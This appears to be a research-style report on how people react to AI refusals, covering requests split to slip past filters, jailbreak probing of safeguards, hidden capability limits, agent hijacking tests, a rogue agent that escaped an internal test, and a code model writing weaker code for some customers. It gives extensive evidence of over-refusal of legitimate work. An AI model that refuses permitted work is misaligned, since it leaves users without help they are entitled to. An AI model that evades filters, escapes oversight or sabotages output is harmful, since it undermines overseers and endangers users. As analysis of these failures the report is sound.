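One of the 88 groups into which Clio sorted users' responses is labelled "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals". It covers people who cited urgency, emotional stakes or their own authority to get past the model's resistance. Shao and colleagues don't report its size. It is the only refusal-specific group among the examples they publish, and their definitions of friction don't treat refusal as a separate category. They count this pressure as active recovery, so a high recovery rate is not entirely good news. The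 group could include both a pharmacist who explains that a patient is waiting and someone who invents an emergency.

Before sharing the data, Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. This probably removed many justified refusals, and may have removed some false ones if the method that identified violations made the same mistakes as the safeguards. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the data doesn't show when users left the chat to work elsewhere. The sample ends about a month before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it doesn't cover how people reacted to that model's broader safeguards.

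The study therefore gives a good picture of how people deal with trouble in general, which is usually to keep trying in one of several ways. It would be a mistake to multiply its 78.7% by a provider's refusal rate, because refusals leave users with different options. Users can correct a misunderstanding by saying what they meant, but this may not help after a refusal, since the model may have already understood the request.

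### How people interpret a refusal

What a person does next depends partly on how they interpret the refusal. In August 2025, *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Only 13 of the surveyed users had been refused while seeking support, so the study is useful for showing the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

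Some users already expected a lot from chatbots before they were refused. One had read newspaper articles about people talking to chatbot characters, heard friends describe wonderful conversations, and come to see ChatGPT as a friend. Another had a disability and used a chatbot partly to save her limited energy for the people in her life. For users like these, a refusal could feel personal. One user felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot wouldn't help during an online conflict, despite knowing that it was a machine with safety protocols. The professionals worried that people expected more than the systems could provide, and both they and the users wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a sensitive conversation began.

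Many refusals also seemed to misread the user's purpose. One man remarked that a single drink now made him more tired than when he was young, and received a notice that the model couldn't give medical advice. He concluded that the system was no longer on his side and began to wonder what it would do with the information he had given. Anthropic's help page recommends adding context, a common workaround, but this reaction could make that harder because someone who feels watched has a reason to reveal less. The professionals described a similar reaction in their own work, where clients who feel that a therapist has broken their trust sometimes stop telling the therapist things. A therapist can try to repair the relationship afterward, but the professionals doubted a chatbot could.

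The users responded to refusals in different ways. One, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, eventually decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Another accepted that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third switched from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini, which offered some guidance but didn't go as deep as the user wanted. Tang and colleagues also list abandoning the system as a response.

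Survey participants gave similarly mixed ratings when they judged the psychological effect of sample refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. Across both groups, ratings were higher for long-term effects (4.07) than for immediate ones (3.49). Most of the sample cases came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented. An upsetting refusal can still be the right one, especially when a user is in danger, so distress alone is not evidence of overrefusal. But a refusal that responds to a real risk can still leave the person without help, because some users had turned to a chatbot when they couldn't afford or didn't trust the professional help it recommended.

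People who use AI for creative work describe similar but less painful choices. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 130 Reddit posts and 3,839 comments about moderation in six AI tools, including ChatGPT, Midjourney and Claude. Users discussed false positives in five of the six. They traded theories about which words caused them, and one believed that an image tool rejected "headshot" because of its violent meaning. Some asked the model why it had blocked them and received explanations that made no sense. Rewording is therefore largely guesswork, and a user may change several harmless details before finding the one that triggered the refusal, if any single detail did.

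One former user of the image generator DALL-E had received so many warnings "for nothing" that they would drop ideas before typing them because they worried about setting off another. Eventually they stopped using the tool.

Gao and colleagues don't report how often users rephrase or leave, and people with complaints are more likely to post on Reddit. Their review of 14 tools' policies, mostly collected in September 2024, helps explain why users resort to workarounds, since many have no other way to challenge a refusal. Only five tools clearly described a way to appeal outside legal channels, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked requests. DreamStudio, an image generator, told users who were unhappy with a blurred image to try a different prompt.

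### When an honest explanation backfires

Explaining why a request is legitimate may make a refusal more likely, even though it seems the most honest workaround. The main evidence is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). It uses 2,390 prompts from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The study tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

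Together the models refused 12.2% of the prompts. Claude refused 19.5% and Llama 6.6%. Refusals were concentrated in tasks that resemble an attacker's work. The models refused 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to break into, but none of the requests to analyze logs. A student under attack has little time to reword a prompt, so these users can probably put less effort into a workaround than people doing most other work.

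Some prompts contained a sign of authorization, such as a mention of the defending team or the competition. The models refused 21.8% of these and 11.6% of the others. This difference alone doesn't prove that explaining led to more refusals. Students have more reason to explain when they ask for something that looks dangerous, so the explained requests may have been riskier to begin with.

Campbell and colleagues tested this by removing the signs of authorization from refused prompts while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate for these tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. Models' answers vary at random, so some of the refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any change. And if the researchers didn't rerun the other prompts in the group, the rate could fall but not rise. Resending the original prompts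 as well would have shown how much of the drop came from the edits.

The numbers are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 100 to 150 conversations contained a sign of authorization, so the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% amounts to roughly ten answers. By the same arithmetic, only about ten prompts combined authorization with words like "exploit", the group whose 50.0% refusal rate Campbell and colleagues call "particularly striking".

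The automatic labels add some uncertainty. The search for authorization also counted phrases such as "our network" and the word "defender", which could refer to Microsoft's antivirus software. Another search, which used stock phrases to identify refusals, labeled 50.0% of a sample of 200 responses as refusals, while human reviewers labeled 35.0%. The researchers acknowledge that the overall refusal rates are therefore probably too high. The sample had a much higher share of apparent refusals than the full set, so it can't be used to calculate exactly how much to subtract.

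Still, the result agrees with Weidener and colleagues' small test in protein design, where Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, refused more often when the instructions vouched for the user. Together, the two results suggest that more context doesn't always help, but they don't establish that it usually hurts.

Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons why explaining a request might backfire. The explanation could signal that the request is sensitive, since nobody needs to justify an ordinary question. Attackers also often pretend to be security researchers, so models may have learned to associate claims of authorization with jailbreaks.

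An example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 security requests come from attackers. Six of the ten claim to be authorized, but only 99 of the 990 legitimate users say so. Of the 105 requests that contain the claim, 6 are malicious, or nearly 6%, compared with 1% of all requests. A model trained on these examples could correctly treat the claim as a warning sign, even though 99 of the 105 people who made it were telling the truth. Legitimate users could weaken the signal if they all explained themselves, but no single user can make the others do so.

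Models might be fairer if they ignored what users say about their intentions altogether. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should judge a cybersecurity request mainly by its technical content, because malicious users can disguise their purpose. In one example, three leading models refused a request with an openly malicious introduction but complied with a request for identical actions that was introduced differently. So a user's stated intentions can change the outcome even though nobody has checked whether they are true. If models followed the paper's advice, an honest explanation would no longer backfire, but it wouldn't help much either.

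For now, users can't easily predict how explaining a request will affect the response. If people find that saying less works better, they will stop explaining, and the system will have even less information to tell defenders from attackers. The competition study can't show whether this happens, because it covers single prompts and not what the students did after a refusal.

### How often do people split a task?

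None of these studies measures how often a refusal leads someone to split a task into smaller requests. Kireyev's categories don't include splitting, so if a user asked for one harmless part of a refused project, the judge could have labeled the message as a retry or a new topic. Tang and colleagues asked users to describe refusals they had received but report no rates for particular workarounds. A survey of ordinary users with separate questions about rephrasing, splitting tasks and switching tools would provide the missing data.

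The closest available figure is Shao and colleagues' score for how far people divided their work into steps. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average was 2.46, and 41% of conversations scored 1, meaning the user asked for the whole result at once. Most people therefore don't seem to divide their work much by default. However, the score covers every conversation, not only those with a refusal, and people split tasks for many reasons, such as to check one part before starting the next.

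Shao and colleagues could compare the score in the refusal group with the score elsewhere, because their data link each measure to all the others. A higher score in the refusal group would suggest splitting, but it wouldn't show whether the refusal or the splitting came first. A provider could get a better answer by following the same accounts across separate chats for about a day after a refusal, and comparing them with accounts that had sent nearly the same request and received an answer. That would extend Kireyev's method from the next message to the user's next few attempts. It would also identify people who abandoned a prompt and returned an hour later with the first of five smaller ones. In the existing data, these people look as if they had given up.

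## What splitting, fallback and interruption do to the work

A user who splits a blocked request into five smaller ones and returns an hour later may finish the job, but the result may be worse than the original request would have produced. The same is true of a user who falls back on a weaker model. In a long automated job, a single block can stop all the work and leave files half-finished. Published tests measure how much fallback worsens results for some kinds of work, but the evidence on splitting and interruption is less direct.

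### Splitting a task

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of giving a model its task in pieces, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks with known answers and split each instruction into "shards" that together contain the same information. One was a school maths problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and needs 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The numbers arrive one at a time in later messages, so any answer to the first message has to be a guess.

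Another language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries. They also gave each model the tasks in two single-message forms, the original instruction and a bulleted list of all the shards. When the shards arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths problems. The rewording explains little of the drop, because models given the list kept 95.1% of their original scores on average.

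Most of this was a loss of consistency. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). Good runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad more than doubled, to about 50 points. So a user who splits one task and gets a fine result could easily conclude that splitting does no harm.

The models often proposed a complete solution before they had all the requirements, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then built on these attempts instead of starting again, so their answers grew longer and kept old mistakes. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long replies made matters worse by introducing more assumptions, which the models could later confuse with what the user had said.

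In a smaller experiment with 31 fairly complex tasks, splitting the instruction into just two parts widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather all their requirements into one message and start a new chat. That is little help to someone who is splitting a task to avoid a filter, because the combined message may be what the filter blocked. Repeating all the earlier pieces with each new one, which improved results by 15–20%, has the same drawback.

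These figures don't measure how much splitting harms the work of people who do it to get past a filter. The shards were deliberately vague, but a programmer who splits a port into modules can describe each one fully, with its inputs, outputs and tests. Laban and colleagues expect the loss to be greatest when each new piece changes the whole solution, which a self-contained module is less likely to do. But users may be worse off in other ways, because every simulated conversation opened with the overall goal, which a user may leave out to avoid a block. Without it, the model might choose a data format that suits one piece but not the rest of the project. Putting each piece in a separate chat keeps early mistakes from carrying over, but the user then has to fit the pieces together alone.

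The strongest models in the test, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and later research suggests that the loss can shrink. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. It reports that performance recovered substantially when a system rewrote the user's input to clarify the intention. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including the small Llama 3.1 8B, on the answers they had given when the instructions were complete, and concludes that the gap caused by missing details is "largely closeable".

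Neither result shows how well the leading commercial models now cope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a hint. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some filters lifted for a small group of vetted partners. Specialists who tested an early version on chemistry tasks noted "weak constraint carryover across long sessions", meaning that requirements from earlier in the work could get lost. This observation is unquantified, but it resembles the older problem.

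Splitting can also improve the work. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents sharing the work. Opus 4.8 improved from 84.3% to 88.5%. Part of the gain may come from more searching in total rather than from dividing the work. But a planner that sees the whole job can split it into fairly independent parts, give each agent full instructions and check that the results agree. A user avoiding a filter has to split the job wherever the filter triggers, which may separate parts that depend on each other.

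People seem reluctant to divide their most important work. In Shao and colleagues' Claude.ai data, conversations lengthened from 6.5 turns for the most trivial tasks to 12.4 for those with the highest stakes. The score for dividing work into steps rose at first as the stakes increased, but dipped slightly for high-stakes tasks. Shao and colleagues suggest that people may treat such a task as a coherent whole. If so, a filter that makes them split it disrupts how they usually work on the tasks where mistakes matter most.

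A provider could measure the effect of splitting directly because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model. People with access to Mythos 5 could submit some tasks whole and others in pieces that Fable 5's filters would accept. Specialists would grade the finished work without knowing which method had produced it. Any consistent difference in quality would come from the splitting and from whatever users left out to get each piece accepted. The test should also record how long users take, because they may maintain quality by spending more time on the work.

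### Falling back to a weaker model

When a filter sends a request to a weaker model, the loss is the difference in performance between the two models on that kind of task. Mythos 5's scores are a good estimate of how Fable 5 would score without a filter. The table uses Anthropic's figures to compare them with the scores of Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch.

| Kind of work | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
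|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 11.1 |
| Carrying out tasks through a command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.0 | 82.7 | 5.3 |
| Inferring a biomolecule's function from its structure | 87.2 | 79.0 | 8.2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7 | 59.6 | 7.1 |
| Analyzing gene activity in single cells | 59.3 | 58.2 | 1.1 |
| Answering biology questions from patents | 79.8 | 68.8 | 11.0 |
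| Answering biology questions from clinical-trial records | 91.2 | 85.3 | 5.9 |

A biologist who falls back to Opus 4.8 may therefore lose almost nothing on a single-cell dataset and quite a lot on a patent search. The relevant benchmark depends on the kind of work, not on which filter blocked it. Patro's port of salmon was a programming job, so the software test is a better guide to his loss than the biology tests. On that test, Opus 4.8 fails about one task in nine that Mythos 5 would be expected to solve. A complete port is also much larger than the usual benchmark task, and Anthropic says Fable 5's lead grows with the length and complexity of the work.

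Terminal-Bench gives a more direct measurement, since Anthropic also ran it on Fable 5 with the filters on. Each model attempted 89 tasks five times. With the filters on, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and in 20.9% of its trials it hit a filter and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. Although only those trials fell back, the filters lowered Fable 5's score by 3.7 points, about 70% of its 5.3-point unfiltered lead over Opus 4.8.

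Multiplying the 5.3-point gap by the 20.9% fallback rate gives an expected loss of only 1.1 points, but the actual loss was 3.7 points. If all of that loss came from the trials that fell back, their success rate dropped by about 18 percentage points. One likely reason is that the filters reacted to security tasks, where Mythos 5 is much stronger than Opus 4.8. Changing models partway through a task may also hurt performance. Chance could account for part of the difference, because 89 tasks is a small set and results on the same task tend to be similar.

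People also disagree about what to compare the fallback with. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic would never have given the public Mythos 5, so without the filters everyone would have had Opus 4.8 all the time. By that standard, a user who falls back loses nothing compared with the week before. This is a reasonable defense of releasing Fable 5 with broad filters, but it doesn't help much with deciding how broad they should be, because every false positive Anthropic removes would immediately give a legitimate user the better model.

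The loss may be largest in cybersecurity, where the filters are meant to remove Fable 5's entire advantage. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, but that the filters reduce Fable 5 to about Opus 4.8's level on cyber tasks. This gap matters more to defenders on some tasks than on others, and Anthropic has since let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code.

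### The hidden limits of June 2026

All these estimates assume that someone knows when a weaker answer has arrived. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, users could tell when its biology and cybersecurity filters had weakened an answer, but not when its limits on frontier AI development had. The launch announcement did not mention those limits. Anthropic described them in the 319-page system card, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activations or adjusting some of its parameters. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

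Anthropic's stated aim was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers who were likely to ignore them. It kept the limits secret because people can probe a visible safeguard, and *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) explains how. Many automated jailbreaks send a long series of slightly different prompts and use each response to choose the next prompt. A notice that a filter has flagged a prompt is a clear signal for making that choice, while a slightly worse answer provides very little information.

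Legitimate users need the same signal. A researcher who sees the notice can report a mistake or check the answer more carefully. Without it, the only clue is a poor answer, and models give poor answers for many other reasons.

Suppose a limited answer is always poor and 5% of ordinary answers are poor too. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of a user's requests, it causes only about 0.6% of that user's poor answers. If it affects 30% of them, as it might for someone who builds training systems, it causes about 90%. The first user would waste a lot of time blaming the safeguard, and the second would waste time rewriting prompts that weren't the problem. Neither can tell which situation applies, because only Anthropic knows the rate for each user.

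Complaints began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Making the limits visible would address Lambert's question but not Howard's objection.

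Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. It also warned that keeping the visible version robust would mean more false positives for a while. More users would therefore get somewhat worse responses, but they would know about it.

Mowshowitz thinks a visible fallback in 0.3% of cases clearly does less damage than a hidden safeguard that acts in 0.03% of cases but makes people worry about 3% of them. He made up the last figure for the sake of argument, but there is some evidence of the worry. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author and friends in AI safety research could not tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and so were "extremely hesitant to use Fable". Anyone who avoided the model for this reason lost its advantage on every task, including those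 the safeguard would never have affected.

A visible fallback can be mild by comparison. One commenter on the same post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and said the work was so good that they would not have known about the change without the notice. Anthropic's original passage gave no figure for how much worse the hidden limits would make an answer. The company's tests during development showed that such methods can misfire, because early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic could have measured the loss in quality by running the same requests with the limits on and off. Outsiders with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could have attempted a rough comparison.

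### Interrupting a long job

When an agent's job has many steps, a filter can stop it at any of them. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated protein-design pipeline ends the run, and they cite a test in which three of six leading models refused every task. Developers who use Fable 5 through the API without setting up a fallback also risk having a refusal end the run.

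If every Terminal-Bench trial that hit a filter had failed, Fable 5 could have completed at most 79.1% of its trials, compared with 82.7% for Opus 4.8. A developer who switched to Fable 5, the stronger model, but forgot to set up the fallback could have paid more for worse results on these tasks.

The risk also grows quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each step of a harmless job has a 2% chance of a false refusal, and one refusal ends the run. The chance of completing 20 steps is then 0.98^20, or about 67%. The other third of runs would stop early, after an average of nearly nine completed steps. Only about 13% of 100-step runs would finish. Twenty steps is a realistic length, since Fable 5 averaged 19.8 turns per task on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office, web and data work. For 95% of 20-step runs to finish, a provider would have to cut the false-refusal rate to about 0.26% per step.

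The same arithmetic applies to people who split a task by hand. If each of five requests has a 2% risk of a false refusal, the chance of at least one is almost 10%. Splitting a task to get around one block can therefore lead to another, unless the smaller requests are much less likely to trigger the filter.

The calculation assumes that a refusal at one step doesn't change the chance of a refusal at the others. In practice, refusals probably cluster. A project with a pathogen's name in every file may trigger a filter repeatedly, while a spreadsheet job never does. In the most extreme case, a filter would block every step in 2% of runs and no steps in the rest, so the average refusal rate would still be 2% per step, but 98% of runs would finish. At the same average rate, more clustering means that refusals stop fewer runs, but they affect the same people each time.

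Retries help most when refusals are random. If a second attempt is just as likely to succeed as the first, the chance that a step stops the run falls from 2% to 0.04%, and more than 99% of 20-step runs finish. If only half of the blocked steps pass on the second attempt, about 82% of runs finish. If something in a file triggers the filter, the identical request will probably fail again, and the agent needs a different prompt or another model. Anthropic's automatic fallback switches to another model, so the run continues but with lower quality.

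All of this depends on whether the agent's software detects the refusal. When a model declines in ordinary prose, an agent could save that text as the result of the step and continue. The run would then appear complete with a piece missing, and the user would have to check the work to find the gap.

When a run stops, the damage depends mostly on what the agent has saved and how soon someone returns. A job that stops at midnight may lose eight hours, even if the block was trivial. The 67% figure doesn't include this damage, and it rests on an assumed refusal rate. A provider could replace the assumption with measurements by running a sample of harmless jobs with the filters on and off and recording how many finished, how long the stopped ones waited and how much work people had to repeat.

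## When users move to other models

If rewording a request fails and the fallback model refuses too, a user can take the work to another company's model. The best-documented case began in July 2026, when the security team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The team first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial models through their APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

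The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, which means its parameters are published and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a provider's filters. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, whereas Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The credentials in the log also stayed on the company's own systems.

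The team saved days by using AI for the analysis at all, so the time saved doesn't measure what it gained by switching models. Hugging Face doesn't report how long the blocked attempts took, or whether another model would have found anything that GLM-5.2 missed. The block probably delayed the team at a bad moment and may have made the analysis somewhat worse, but it didn't prevent it.

Hugging Face later published a longer account that named the hosted models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Some requests evidently got through. Fable normally passes flagged cybersecurity requests to an Opus model, but that fallback would have been of limited use because Opus was refusing requests too. The only models Hugging Face has named come from one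 company, although much of the commentary treated the case as a failure of US models in general.

Providers have a reason for blocking such work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) notes that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models by presenting attacks as legitimate defense work. A filter that accepted an incident responder's explanation would have to accept the same explanation from an attacker with similar files. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a vetted model they can run themselves ready before an incident.

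Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was less accommodating. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), he says that a team in the middle of an incident can't have its tools refusing to examine malicious files "or getting your account flagged". Forlini points out that Delangue's business depends on open models, and Delangue doesn't say that anyone flagged Hugging Face's account. Still, a security team that fears losing its account might not try a hosted model at all.

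Hugging Face also complained that the safeguards restricted its own team while the attacker was not bound by any usage policy. OpenAI (2026) later found that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which had escaped from an internal test. For that test, OpenAI had reduced the models' cyber refusals and turned off the filters it uses in its products. An ordinary criminal could not have obtained the models in that state. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what attackers can usually get, though it is still good evidence of how a block can hinder a defender.

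OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access program, a form of verified access that could keep such users from leaving. By then the team had already begun its analysis with open models. It could switch quickly because Hugging Face works with open models every day and had the hardware to run a large one. Few other organizations could have done the same. A hospital's security team, for example, would probably have neither the hardware nor the experience. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one person asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a team without an expensive server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough.

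### What people choose when one model refuses

One incident can't show how often refusals drive people away, but far more data exists on which response people prefer when they see two models' answers side by side. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and then vote for the better response or declare a tie. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or appropriateness, from technical ones, in which the model lacks some ability or information, and was right about 88% of the time on responses held back for testing.

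Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time, technical refusals 13%, and responses in which the model raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task 27%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, response length and several other differences, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical refusal.

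Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal feels like a judgment of the user, whereas a technical one is easier to accept as a limit of the system. Another possible explanation is that a technical refusal is sometimes better than the competing answer. If one model refuses to give today's gold price because it can't look it up, and the other makes up a figure, some voters will notice that the refusal is better. Refusing to tell a harmless joke doesn't protect the user from a false answer in this way. Pasch acknowledges that the votes don't reveal people's reasons.

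The votes also don't separate false refusals from justified ones. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. These unflagged prompts were often about things like jokes or cheating in video games, and refusals of them won 7% of the time. Refusals of flagged prompts won only 11% of the time, presumably because someone who asks for something harmful also prefers the model that provides it. To eliminate the whole penalty, a provider would have to answer harmful requests too.

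Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the responses, so a penalty of 37 points for each would lower a typical model's overall win rate by about one point. For someone whose work triggers a refusal one time in five, the same penalty would lower it by more than seven points. A provider could therefore do well in a general ranking while losing most of its users who are biologists or security analysts.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same website, now called LMArena, to estimate how refusal policies affect market shares. The paper's discrete choice model assumes that each person picks the option they value most. From many observed choices, it estimates how much each feature of an option adds to or subtracts from its value. The model includes answer quality, the possibility of a refusal, and whether people choose to send safe or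 risky prompts. The researchers can then change a provider's refusal policy in the model and recalculate every provider's share.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a common version of the method, an option's share is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If a proprietary model has a value of 2 and an open-weight rival has a value of 1, the proprietary model gets e²/(e² + e), or about 73% of the choices. If refusals reduce its value by 2 on risky prompts, its share of those prompts falls to about 27%. If one prompt in ten is risky, its overall share falls to about 68%. A rule that made the rival refuse the same prompts would also reduce the rival's value by 2 on them, and the proprietary model's overall share would return to about 73%.

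Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that proprietary models give better answers and have larger market shares, but also refuse more. Their strictness lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts, which makes the market less concentrated than it would otherwise be. Requiring the same moderation of all models could increase concentration in favor of the proprietary ones.

A leading provider that moderates strictly therefore loses some users to rivals whose answers are otherwise worse. Weaker providers can compete by answering more prompts, but only while the leaders keep refusing them. In the example, the rival also loses its advantage if the proprietary model starts to answer risky prompts. The users a strict provider loses include novelists and network defenders, but also some people it would rather not serve.

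Voting in an arena is much easier than switching providers. Both responses are already on the screen, and the voter can pick the better one without paying for it or relying on that model for anything else. Someone who switches may need a new account, an employer's approval and different software, and has to accept the new model's weaknesses along with its willingness to answer. Many people would rather keep their usual model and send only the refused work elsewhere. The "market shares" in a model based on votes are therefore predictions of which answers people will prefer, not which services they will subscribe to. Arena visitors also chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they may care more about a single bad answer than most customers do.

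Votes could understate the effect as well, because each one concerns a single exchange, whereas a customer remembers last week's refusals.

### How good the replacement is

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 shortly before Hugging Face turned to it. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The table compares it with two hosted models. CAISI turned off the hosted models' outer filters for these tests, so the scores measure ability rather than what a blocked user would receive.

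| Kind of work | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting tools to another programming language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Solving security puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Answering hard science questions (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

The tasks in PortBench are close to what Patro wanted from Fable 5 when it blocked his rewrite of salmon. A programmer in his position would probably get a better port from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, than from GLM-5.2, and a better one still from GPT-5.5 if OpenAI's filters allowed it. Switching to a model that refuses less can therefore lower quality more than accepting the fallback would.

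The result changes if the fallback refuses too. On the security puzzles, GLM-5.2's score is about 81% of Opus 4.8's. If Opus refused more than about 19% of the puzzles, and those were no harder than the rest, GLM-5.2 would solve more puzzles overall. That refusal rate is not extreme, since an older Claude model refused 19.5% of the prompts in Campbell and colleagues' study of student defenders. GLM-5.2 could easily be the better tool for a team that meets refusals as often as Hugging Face did.

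### Whether the replacement is less safe

People who worry about users leaving often say that those users will end up with less safe tools. "Less safe" could mean that the new model helps more readily with harm, that its output is less secure, that nobody can watch for misuse, or that the user's data is more exposed. A tool can be worse in one of these respects and better in another.

GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals than the hosted US models. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests that CAISI sent it, even with publicly available jailbreaks, but it never refused on ten longer tasks in which it had to develop an exploit as an agent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, although less often than the other Chinese models in the test. Anyone who runs a copy can also remove the remaining refusals. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese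 model, looks similar. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

These weak refusals matter mostly because of what other people could do with the model. Hugging Face's defenders wanted a model that wouldn't refuse, and using one didn't make them more dangerous. Attackers could download GLM-5.2 whether or not Hugging Face did.

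Another risk is agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document get an agent to do something its user never asked for. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US ones. A team that moves from a hosted US model to GLM-5.2 therefore probably loses some protection, but it could lose more with another open-weight model.

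Most of the evidence on the security of the output is about code. In October 2026 the company Hirundo published a test of Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*). Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web app for storing users' secrets, changing only the customer named in the instructions, and then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits. Apps for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to expose every user's secrets to anyone with an account. Telling the model to write secure code didn't remove the problem.

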